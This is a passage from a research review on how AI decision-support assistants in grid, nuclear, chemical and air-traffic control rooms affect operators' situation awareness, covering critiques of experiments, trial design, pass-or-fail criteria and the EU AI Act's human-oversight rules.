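Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, compared body signals from 20 participants without the assistant and 21 with it. They adjusted most measurements for each person's readings before the first critical alarm or at rest. During the alarm, pupils were smaller with the assistant (p = 0.003 overall). They measured 3.30 compared with 3.63 in the first scenario, presumably in millimetres, and the difference was similar in the other two. Pulse was about eight beats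 per minute lower with the assistant, but neither this difference nor those in skin temperature and skin conductance were significant.

The researchers call the pupil measurements strong evidence of lower cognitive load, but the p-value probably overstates the strength of that evidence. The degrees of freedom imply 91 separate observations, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's three scenarios as if they came from three people. In the extreme case, where each person's adjusted readings were the same in all three scenarios, the test statistic would shrink to about a third of its reported value and the difference would no longer be significant. The true strength of the evidence lies between that case and the reported result. Pupils also respond to light, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the screen, so differences in brightness could have affected the readings.

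Even a solid finding of smaller pupils would leave open how the assistant affects situation awareness. Pupils may shrink because the assistant has removed pointless searching, or because the operator has stopped thinking about the plant. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the assisted group may have found the task less demanding or less engaging. The 2025 analysis includes no awareness scores that could distinguish between these explanations.

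### What a repeat study would need to change

Amazu and colleagues have published their data, so some of the uncertainty could be resolved without new participants. Another team could compare the answers to the third probe alone and check whether, within the assistant group, people questioned earlier scored lower. The logs also record which procedure each participant had open. If people without the assistant predicted the plant's behaviour well only when the relevant procedure was open, their advantage came largely from reading it.

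A new experiment should ask all participants the same questions about the plant, such as "What will the tank pressure be in three minutes if you change nothing else?" Researchers can get the numerical answer by running the simulator forward, so they would no longer have to judge how well someone explains things. Where explanations matter, raters could score transcripts with references to the assistant removed.

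Choosing when to ask is harder. At a fixed time, such as minute 2, someone with the assistant may already have restored the nitrogen flow while someone without it is still watching the pressure fall. If the researchers instead wait until each person has acted, the unaided participants will have had several more minutes to study the plant. Neither choice is fair by itself, so each participant should answer at a fixed time in one scenario and after the first action in another, with the order varied. The order of the scenarios should also vary, because in the original experiment the hardest one always came last, when people had the most practice and were probably the most tired.

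The suggestion box must also be ready before the first participant arrives. During testing, the researchers added a button for accepting suggestions after some frustrated participants had gone back to the procedures. Participants who tried to follow both the procedures and the assistant sometimes thought the two contradicted each other. A repeat could include a version that shows the advice beside the matching step of the procedure, to test whether people keep more of their understanding when they can see where the advice fits.

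Licensed operators might behave differently from the students. Abbas and colleagues noticed that participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, so experienced operators might use the assistant less and lose less situation awareness. They might also recognise bad advice more easily.

Most importantly, the assistant has to be wrong at least once. In the second scenario, the researchers could let it keep its initial, mistaken diagnosis of a broken control valve, so that it goes on recommending a manual nitrogen flow from a supply that has failed. A participant who expects the pressure to recover and sees that it doesn't has reason to look for another cause and switch to the backup, while one who is only carrying out the steps may keep adjusting the valve even though no nitrogen is reaching it. Running the same fault without the assistant would show how many people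 find the backup on their own.

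## What studies of other automation and other forms of advice found

The chemical plant experiments compared one assistant with no assistant, so they can't show whether a different kind of assistant would have left participants better informed. Older research on automation helps because it compared systems that did different amounts of the operator's work. Newer experiments varied how much people could see of how an assistant worked, or how much they knew before its advice appeared.

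### When the machine does more of the work

The degree of automation is how much of the work a machine does. Researchers usually divide that work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A screen that collects line loadings automates the first stage, and software that forecasts a loading of 142% at 19:00 automates part of the second. Software that recommends opening a coupler automates part of the third, and software that opened the coupler itself would also automate the fourth. The degree of automation also rises when the machine does more within a stage, for example by showing operators one plan instead of a list of 20.

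In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. On this view, more automation improves results while it works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this "lumberjack effect" in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures the correlation between the two rankings. Tau ranges from −1, when the result fell with every increase in automation, to +1, when it rose with every increase.

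| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation clearly helps with routine work, but it is much less certain that it reduces situation awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and did not change significantly in four. The p-value for the average was 0.049 in a one-sided test, which tests only for a loss, and would be about 0.10 in an ordinary two-sided test. However, the researchers counted every non-significant difference as a tie, and two of the four experiments without a significant difference could easily have missed a real loss, because one had only six participants and the other had three per condition.

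The meta-analysis also counted errors such as following wrong advice as evidence about awareness, together with SAGAT and SART scores. Those errors are only indirect evidence, because an operator may notice that a recommendation looks odd and follow it anyway.

The researchers' most important finding for AI assistants is that the harm was most likely when automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. In six experiments where it did so, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. If that pattern is general, a forecast is safer than a recommendation. A plausible reason is that people tend to remember what they have worked out themselves better than what someone has told them.

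The individual results support this conclusion less than the average does. Only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. Three measured awareness, and only one of them found a loss. The average tau for awareness across these three is about −0.24, no worse than in the full set. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect that operators who rely on recommendations will struggle more after a failure, but it doesn't show that recommendations reduce awareness more than forecasts do.

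### Nuclear crews and the missing trade-off

Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students, mostly on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, had argued that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, so laboratory results may not predict what happens in a real plant. They then looked for the trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that awareness rose with the degree of automation, but that they did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance when something failed.

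Eight three-person crews each worked through four scenarios. A computerised procedure system gave them a different level of help in each one, from none to a high degree of automation. The crew first spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown set off the same valves again. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to prevent a rapid loss of coolant.

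To measure awareness, the researchers asked the operators after each scenario how important various process parameters had been, then counted how often their answers agreed with those of experts. Agreement rose with more automation (p = 0.01). Wickens and colleagues object that knowing that a valve's state matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. The questionnaire also came at the end, when the crew might have only just worked out what was wrong. The researchers have answered that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so the operators did not have to recall an isolated event, and that no awareness measure is well validated for process control. Both points are reasonable, but the questionnaire didn't test whether the operators could predict what the plant would do next.

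The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. Wickens and colleagues point out that the valve failed, not the procedure system, and a tool that helps people deal with faults may well improve their response if it keeps working itself. This objection is only partly right, because the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure from continuing. The scenario is more like the grid operator's jammed coupler than a wrong forecast, so a good result in it doesn't show that operators would notice a wrong forecast.

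A stuck valve appeared in all four scenarios, so it could surprise each crew only once. Even so, some crews never found the solution, and others did not apply it again when the problem came back.

Another objection was that eight crews are too few to detect anything but large differences. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they put the power of this analysis at 94%. A large loss of performance in this setting is therefore unlikely, although the analysis doesn't correct for the weak measure of awareness.

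The operators felt more out of the loop as automation increased, a statistically reliable trend. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. The researchers have suggested that the crews may have been unfamiliar with the new system or disliked it. Self-ratings are no better a test of knowledge here than in SART, but they are a reason not to treat the rise in the questionnaire scores as proof that the crews understood more. The crews judged more accurately which parameters mattered, but nobody tested whether they knew the current values or what would happen next.

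### What could explain the different results

Expertise alone probably does not explain why the nuclear crews' results differ from the meta-analysis. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it was reliable (p = 0.01). When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). This pattern matches the lumberjack effect, even though the controllers were professionals. However, the experiment did not test awareness directly.

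The type of task may matter more. Across the 87 studies combined in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, task type was more strongly associated with awareness than any other factor. The nuclear crews followed a procedure step by step, which gave them a reason to look at each part of the system in turn even when software did some of the steps. An operator who supervises a continuous process has no such prompts.

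The same assistant could also raise situation awareness in one control room and lower it in another, depending on what other work competes for the operators' attention. Automation frees up time, which operators can spend watching the process or doing something else. A grid operator who no longer has to search for switching plans may study the evening forecast more carefully. If the company uses the time saved to give that operator a second desk, the freed time goes there instead.

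Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, compared levels of automation in rail signalling, a task closer to real control room work than most laboratory tasks. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in normal running and during disruption. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. This consistency is useful for a railway, but it may only mean that the software set most of the routes in the same way for everyone. Neither consistent performance nor lower workload shows that signallers would know where the trains were if the software stopped.

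Since the nuclear study, researchers on both sides have largely come to agree that most experiments use unrealistic failures. In a typical laboratory study, the automation fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In a control room, failures usually have causes. An assistant may do badly in thunderstorms or when its maintenance list is out of date, and an experienced operator can learn to check it more carefully then. Operators cannot use that knowledge when failures are random, so such a study could make an assistant look more harmful than it would be with experienced staff. Planted failures should have a cause that operators could recognise, like the maintenance outage in the grid protocol.

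### Showing operators how the assistant works

One common remedy is transparency, a term with two opposite meanings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing into" the automation from "seeing through" it. Operators see into a system when the display shows its goals, reasoning and actions, and see through it when it works so unobtrusively that they seem to control the process directly. The Boeing 737 MAX had automation of the second kind, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command, and two of the aircraft crashed. In research on AI assistants, transparency nearly always means seeing into the system.

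*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on automation transparency with licensed nuclear crews. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of local automatic devices, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own display, and the benefit did not appear.

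One possible reason is that an operator who sees that an interlock is holding a valve closed learns about the plant as well as the interlock. A separate display about a procedure system mainly shows what that system is doing, and reading it takes time away from the plant displays. The experiments did not test whether this is the reason, but if it is, an assistant's explanations should appear next to the process data they refer to. The experiments measured performance, so they do not show whether awareness also changed.

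Military researchers have developed a more detailed scheme, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. At the first level, the display shows the system's goal. The second level adds the system's reasoning, and the third adds the predicted outcome of following its advice. For a grid assistant, a third-level message might be "If you open this coupler at 17:00, the worst-case loading at 19:00 will be 96%."

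Skraaning and colleagues found little evidence that the model improves awareness, despite its name. Of the five experimental papers they checked for effects on awareness, three reported no results on it, one found no effect, and one found several effects in the expected direction, which Skraaning and colleagues describe as small. They also criticise the designs as inconsistent, because different displays put different information at the same level. This makes it hard to tell, when an expected result doesn't appear, whether the idea is wrong or the display did not implement it.

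Koen van de Merwe and colleagues were more optimistic in a 2022 systematic review of 17 experiments. They found an overall trend towards better awareness and performance without higher workload, although results varied between tasks. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues then tested 34 ship's navigators, who had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. This design can test whether people follow the system's reasoning. To test whether they could manage without the system, an evaluator would also have to switch it off and ask them about the surrounding ships.

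### Knowing the assistant better without doing better

People can also learn about an assistant before they start work. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of preparing 60 people for a simulated search mission. Participants flew one aircraft and could give orders to another flown by a computer program. One group read a six-page description of the program, one practised with it, and a control group got only basic instructions.

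Participants who had read the description understood the program's design best and were quickest to adopt more sophisticated strategies, but they took fewer risks, which kept their scores down. Those who had practised with the program understood its workings less well but were more willing to experiment. The most useful facts were simple, such as how the program chose its next target and that its aircraft could survive more damage. Most participants found the formulas behind its decisions too complicated to use during the mission.

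The study tested awareness of the mission and knowledge of the program separately. During SAGAT freezes, each person answered 48 questions about the current situation, and a quiz at the end asked what the program would do in three new cases. Three questions are too few to distinguish between people reliably. The separation was also incomplete, because some SAGAT questions asked where the program's aircraft was and how much damage it had taken.

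### Giving people the facts before the advice

An assistant might do less harm if operators formed their own view before its recommendation appeared. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested a related idea with participants recruited online. Participants played a commander orbiting Mars who had to decide whether a probe should land. An "AI Mission Computer" also assessed the landing.

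A third of the participants got no information about the conditions. Another third saw the positions of the satellites, the dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. The rest saw the same information and had to answer a question about each item. Everybody then saw six charts of the planned trajectory, and half had to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain. Every participant decided whether to land, saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision. Each person did this ten times. In the first experiment, with 90 people, the computer was always right. In the second, with another 90, it was right 60% of the time and was wrong in particular weather.

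Knowing the conditions made participants less likely to agree with the computer's wrong recommendations in their final decisions (p = 0.0006), but they still accepted roughly 40% of them. They also reported more mental demand and effort.

Making people mark the charts had no clear benefit. It did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong recommendations or change what the researchers call shared situation awareness (p = 0.12 for both). In their discussion, the researchers describe the technique as effective with an unreliable AI, but they conclude that they cannot call it useful overall. With 45 people in each half, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

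"Shared situation awareness" here means only how often a participant's own decision matched the computer's. The researchers treat 60% agreement as ideal in the second experiment because the computer was right 60% of the time. But a participant who agreed with three of the six correct recommendations and three of the four wrong ones would also reach 60% agreement, while making the right decision in only four of the ten cases. Agreement with the wrong recommendations is a better measure because it shows whether participants noticed the errors. Neither figure measures what they knew about the dust storms.

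Srivastava and colleagues say their method concerns the order in which people get information, but all participants made their own decision before seeing the computer's recommendation. The comparison group never saw the weather conditions, so its members could hardly have discovered that the computer failed in some of them. The other groups also saw the computer's assessment of whether the conditions were risky, which was always correct. Some participants in these groups may have used it to reject the wrong recommendation that followed.

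Control room operators normally have process displays already, so the result is mainly a warning against replacing those displays with a recommendation. To test the effect of the order of data and advice alone, an evaluator would give all operators the same grid data and advice, show the advice first in half of the trials, and ask identical questions about the evening's loadings.

### Evidence, questions and rehearsals instead of recommendations

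Some researchers want to move away from recommendations altogether. On the congested Dutch day, different forms of advice could look like this at 16:00:

| Form of advice | What the operator gets | What the operator still has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | "Open the coupler at 17:00" | Why, and whether the advice is right |
| Recommendation with an explanation | The same plan, with the 142% forecast for 19:00 as the reason | Whether the forecast is right and whether another plan would be better |
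| Evidence on several options | Facts for and against each plan the operator is considering | Which plan to choose |
| Question | "Which line do you expect to cause trouble this evening?" | The problem and the plan |
| Rehearsal | A simulator in which to try out a plan | Which plans to try and what the results mean |

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed the third form in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". The software helps people test the options they have in mind by showing evidence for and against each, including any they favour, but does not recommend one.

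The Supportive AI Framework, which researchers developed for the AI4REALNET project, goes further in the same direction. Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025), in *The supportive AI framework*, argue that having to accept or reject recommendations often overstrains people, because the AI takes into account far more data than they can check. The framework has four modes of support:

- Transparency gives the operator information or explains something, for example by showing how one overload affects other lines.
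- Exploration lets the operator try things out, such as a switching plan in a simulator. It also includes searching for evidence for or against the operator's own hypothesis, which is close to Miller's proposal.
- Animation makes the operator think, usually by asking a question or pointing out an anomaly.
- Mirroring shows operators their own habits, such as which parts of the network they tend to overlook.

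Hamouche and colleagues turn these modes into training aims for each level of awareness. For projection, they follow a learning cycle in which people have an experience, reflect on it, draw a general rule and try the rule out. An operator might first see several possible futures branching from the network's present state. After the event, the assistant would ask which signs led the operator to expect a particular outcome. It could then show which signals best predict a bottleneck in the next ten minutes, or that the operator is usually too optimistic. Finally, the operator would change settings in a simulator and see how the forecast changed.

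Some of these functions give the operator more practice at projection than others. The operator can read the projection in the branching futures, but needs to have made one to answer the question about warning signs. An evaluator should therefore test the functions separately, and over several months because the benefit of being asked questions may appear only gradually.

The argument for these approaches is that a person who does part of the reasoning will probably understand more of it. Hamouche and colleagues compare a recommendation system to a teacher who gives students the answers to complex mathematical problems. But the operator's first task is to keep the grid running, and working through the evidence for and against an option takes time. If an alarm leaves three minutes to act, a good recommendation may be safer than evidence the operator still has to weigh. That evidence also comes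 from software, so it can be wrong or incomplete, just as a recommendation can.

A more specific weakness is that operators have to suspect something before they can ask for evidence about it. At 16:00 on the Dutch day, the last few loadings looked flat, and an operator who expected a calm evening would have had no hypothesis to test. An assistant that waited for one would have given no warning until it was too late. An early warning, followed by evidence on the possible remedies, would avoid this problem and still leave the choice to the operator.

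Evaluative AI and the four modes are still proposals for control rooms, without measured benefits for operators' awareness. AI4REALNET plans to test its solutions in evaluation studies. The questions in those studies will need to differ from the assistant's, because operators would already have answers ready for the assistant's questions.

### From fixed rules to language models

Much of this evidence comes from systems far simpler than current AI. The nuclear procedure system followed set steps, the "AI" in the Mars experiment was a script with fixed answers, and the program in the search mission used simple rules. Participants thought they were working with an AI, which may have affected their trust in it, but it could not make the kinds of mistakes a language model makes.

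Macnamara (2026) gives a reason to expect a stronger effect from AI. Traditional automation follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. AI systems adapt to new inputs, and designers often build them to imitate an expert's judgement. People may therefore prefer an AI's information to another person's, even when the AI is less accurate. This bias can also affect what they pay attention to without their noticing.

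Errors may also become harder to recognise as models improve. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role*, a paper on how to apply the Supportive AI Framework, uses the false statements of language models as an example. These are often obvious when the model is weak, but plausible and well hidden when it is strong. An operator who has learned to distrust clumsy or contradictory answers would then have few cues for spotting them.

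That argument is incomplete, because a better model should also make fewer errors. Overall safety depends on how much rarer errors become and how much larger a share of them operators miss. Suppose a weak assistant gives 100 wrong recommendations a year and operators catch 90 of them, while a strong one gives 20 and operators catch 10. Ten errors get through in both cases, although operators catch only half of the strong assistant's errors.

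The wrong advice in a trial of a language-model assistant should be as convincing as the model's real mistakes. An obviously absurd recommendation would test little more than whether the operator was paying attention. The evaluator could collect errors the model has made, such as a fluent explanation that gives the correct loading for the wrong line. Operators should answer a question about the line, such as how heavily loaded it will be at 19:00 if nobody acts, before they say whether they trust the advice.

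## Deciding whether an assistant passes

After the trials, the company has to decide whether to use the assistant. It cannot base that decision on the probe scores alone, because the link between higher situation awareness (SA) and a safer control room is too weak.

### How well awareness predicts performance

Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers on how ten measures of situation awareness relate to performance. The average correlation was 0.26, so awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. If awareness and performance scores both follow a bell curve, the more aware of two randomly chosen operators will perform better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if awareness made no difference.

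Individual results also varied widely, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60, and much of that variation remained unexplained. At 0.60, the more aware of two operators would perform better about 70% of the time, and at −0.15 about 45% of the time. A company therefore can't assume that its own control room is near the average.

Part of the weakness probably comes from the tests. Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. Statisticians can correct for this if they know each test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

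Corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the SA test × reliability of the performance measure)

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation from 0.26 to about 0.38. Awareness would then account for 14% of the variation in performance, with most of the variation still due to decisions, teamwork, equipment and luck.

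Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving SA may not lead to meaningful improvements in performance. A loss of SA can also be hard to detect from performance. If an assistant lowered SA by half a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of 0.26 between SA and performance were causal, performance would drop by 0.13 standard deviations. Even a crossover study like the one in the grid protocol would need more than 450 operators to detect that drop reliably. An evaluator therefore can't infer either SA or performance from the other.

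### When performance rises and awareness falls

In the Turin experiment, people with the assistant acted faster but had lower situation awareness scores. A company that got the same result in a sound trial could make a good case for either passing or failing the assistant.

The best argument for accepting the assistant is that operators and assistant should be judged by their joint result. The public needs a reliable grid, regardless of how well its operators answer questions about it when a simulation is paused. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On that view, awareness matters only because it prevents harm, and a company that rejected an effective assistant over operators' awareness scores would be accepting avoidable blackouts. Operators already rely on machines for many tasks,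 such as calculating line flows.

The best argument for rejecting the assistant is that the operator has to take over when it fails. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or achieve better results with it than either could alone. Better results in a trial are evidence only of the last. Taking over requires enough SA at the moment of failure, and a short trial may not include a serious failure. If operators can't take over, the company has what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

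The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they look, because a full account of the joint result includes the evenings when the assistant fails. Let f be the share of difficult evenings on which it fails, w the share that operators mishandle when it works, and m the share they mishandle when it fails:

Share mishandled = (1 − f) × w + f × m

Take an invented grid with 200 difficult evenings a year. Without an assistant, operators mishandle 2% of them, or four a year. With a working assistant, they mishandle 0.5%. When the assistant fails, operators who have kept their awareness mishandle 10% of the evenings, and operators who have lost it mishandle 40%. The table shows how many evenings they would mishandle in a year:

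| Assistant fails on | Operators have kept their awareness | Operators have lost their awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of difficult evenings | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 5% of difficult evenings | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% of difficult evenings | 2.9 | 8.9 |

When operators have lost their awareness, the company is better off with the assistant if it fails on 1% of the evenings, because 1.8 is less than four, but better off without it if it fails on 5%. The break-even failure rate is 3.8% for operators who have lost their awareness and 15.8% for those who have kept it. In this example, the company can tolerate an assistant that fails about four times as often if its operators keep their awareness.

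The company also has to know the failure rate. After 100 difficult evenings without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), barely below the break-even point of 3.8%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such evenings, or a year and a half on this grid. Engineers can get more cases by running the software on old data, but old data won't include next year's equipment and power flows.

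The table also gives every mishandled evening the same weight. An assistant is most likely to fail when the grid is in an unusual state, for example with several lines out of service, and a mistake may then do far more damage than on an ordinary evening. The company should therefore weight each evening by how much damage a mistake could do.

### Time to recover, and who takes over

How often operators mishandle a failure depends partly on how much time they have. They need to notice the failure, rebuild their picture of the process and act before the harm occurs. Suppose a line will overload at 19:00, opening a coupler takes 40 minutes to arrange and an operator who has lost track of the grid needs 25 minutes to catch up. That operator has to notice the failure by 17:55. In Hildebrandt's air traffic example, the two aircraft could be too close together in four to five minutes, so a controller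 who first had to catch up would have almost no time to act. A drop in probe scores that might be tolerable in the grid control room could therefore be unacceptable in the air traffic centre.

Operators can't start recovering from a failure until they notice it. They notice a blank screen immediately, but may never notice that the assistant is using an out-of-date maintenance list. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a grid assistant, proposed by Marot and colleagues, that sends an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions. The alarm would give operators more time in some failures, but not when the assistant is confidently wrong.

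Somebody also has to be able to take over. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require even a fully automatic system to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, so that people can intervene in fine detail. One operator's loss of awareness matters less if a second operator plans the evening without the assistant, but if both rely on it, they may miss the same overload. The company should test whoever it names as the backup, and it shouldn't count on a colleague whose post it plans to cut.

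A company can also approve an assistant with conditions. It could allow the assistant for planning the next day, when operators have hours to correct a mistake, but not for the last half hour before an overload. It could also schedule regular simulator shifts without the assistant and check whether operators handle failures better afterward.

### Showing that a loss is small enough

A company that accepts some loss of awareness in return for better results needs evidence that the loss is small. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler new treatment isn't much less effective than the old one. Before the trial, they set a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of that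 margin.

Suppose the company sets a margin of 5 percentage points. Operators answer 75% of the probes correctly with their current tools and 72% with the assistant, a change of −3 points with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to +2. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the assistant has no effect on awareness. The data are also compatible with a loss of 8 points, which is more than the company would accept, so the assistant hasn't passed. The trial hasn't shown that the assistant is unacceptable either, because the true change could be a small loss or a gain.

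The same margin gives different verdicts for other results:

| Observed change | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Verdict with a margin of 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −8 to +2 | No | Undecided |
| +1 | −3 to +5 | No | Passes |
| −3 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Yes, a loss | Passes, because the loss is within the margin |
| −9 | −12 to −6 | Yes, a loss | Fails |

An assistant with an observed loss of 3 points would pass only if the trial's interval were less than 2 points either side instead of 5. Narrowing the interval that much would take more than six times as many operators if nothing else changed. This strict test protects the control room, because an assistant that truly lowers operators' scores by 5 points would pass only 2.5% of the time.

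Setting the margin takes judgement. In the grid protocol, each operator answers 24 questions about the future per evening, so a 5-point margin is a little more than one question. One wrong answer about a lightly loaded line hardly matters, but if most operators fail to anticipate the 19:00 overload, they can no longer act as the backup. The company can set a stricter margin for the few questions that a takeover would depend on. It should also use the failure trials to check whether operators whose scores fell within the margin could still recover.

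A poor test makes it easier for the assistant to pass. If the questions are so easy that everyone answers them correctly, the trial will find no loss of awareness, whatever the assistant does. The evaluator can guard against this by adding a condition that ought to reduce awareness, such as hiding one of the usual displays, and checking that scores drop. Operators who ignore the assistant also make the loss look smaller, so the evaluator should also report the result for operators who used it regularly.

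If each version of the assistant is allowed to lower operators' scores by up to 5 points from the previous version, four updates could lower them by 20 points without any version failing. The evaluator should therefore compare operators' scores with each version to their scores from before the first version was introduced.

### Why not average the scores

A company with a long list of results may want to combine SA and anticipation into one index. The result could then depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the assistant lowers the share of correct probe answers from 80% to 50% but raises lead time from 35 to 85 minutes. To average the two, the evaluator has to convert minutes into points:

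| Lead time worth 100 points | Change in anticipation | Change in SA | Change in the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 minutes | +42 | −30 | +6 |
| 240 minutes | +21 | −30 | −5 |

The operators did exactly the same things in both rows, but the assistant improves the index in one and worsens it in the other.

Even with an agreed scale, averaging the two scores lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. Operators may gain lead time by copying the assistant's forecast. They would then lose that lead time when the assistant fails, which is also when they need the situation awareness (SA) they have lost. The average would also count some of the same knowledge twice, because projection is already level 3 of SA.

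Separate limits avoid these problems. The assistant has to pass on awareness of the present, unaided anticipation and performance, and a high score on one can't make up for failing another. But this also makes good assistants more likely to fail. An assistant with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 73% chance of passing all three. The company should reserve pass-or-fail limits for the few results that would change its decision and use the others to explain what happened.

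### The AI4REALNET protocol

Official documents rarely make SA a condition for approval. Among the protocols and rules most relevant to control rooms, only the US nuclear guidance explicitly calls for measuring operators' SA. The EU's AI Act and European aviation guidance imply that SA matters but don't prescribe a test for it.

AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol combines its 62 indicators with 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and technical failures, and the researchers measure how the system recovers. The protocol also covers human factors, namely trust, usability, collaboration, workload and user experience. Situation awareness and anticipation are not on that list, though the 62 indicators may include them.

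CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* states that the protocol aims to assess technical performance, robustness and safety, and "the optimal balance between AI and human". That balance depends on whether the human can still take over, and the simulated failures would be a good opportunity to test this.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* provides for two validation campaigns. The project runs until 31 March 2027, according to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*. AI4REALNET (2026) has promised to release all its results as open source, which would let other researchers check how it measured human factors.

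The framework that Leyli-abadi and colleagues developed in the same project treats SA as part of how operators make decisions. But its key indicators for judging how people and AI work together are acceptability, trust, user experience, decision quality and the division of tasks, and do not include SA. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would allow GridOptions to move on to more advanced forms of interaction once it has proved reliable, robust and explainable. These are all properties of the software, so a tool could have them while operators gradually lose the ability to manage without it.

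### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, monitor their operation, interpret their output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*). The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

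These duties mostly concern operators' knowledge of the AI rather than of the grid. But under Article 14, overseers are also expected to detect anomalies, and operators can hardly recognise a wrong forecast without some understanding of the grid. The article therefore implies a need for SA but doesn't name it or require anyone to measure it.

Compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, will be difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider's tests could miss a loss of situation awareness that appears only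 when the grid company gives each operator two desks.

Article 14 does not apply to control rooms yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management.

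Article 14 may not apply to some assistants. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, but doesn't list railways, air traffic control or chemical plants. Assistants in those unlisted settings would come under Article 14 only by another route, such as the rules for regulated products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission has to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead of applying the full AI Act directly to machinery.

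Even on the power grid, whether an assistant has a safety function depends largely on the purpose its provider gives it. Under Recital 7 of the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for user assistance or performance optimisation. A tool that helps operators prevent overloads seems to have a safety purpose, but a provider could market similar software as a way to reduce the cost of congestion. Operators might rely on both tools in the same way and lose the same awareness. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a comprehensive risk assessment, including compliance requirements, as the first step for GridOptions.

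### Aviation and nuclear guidance

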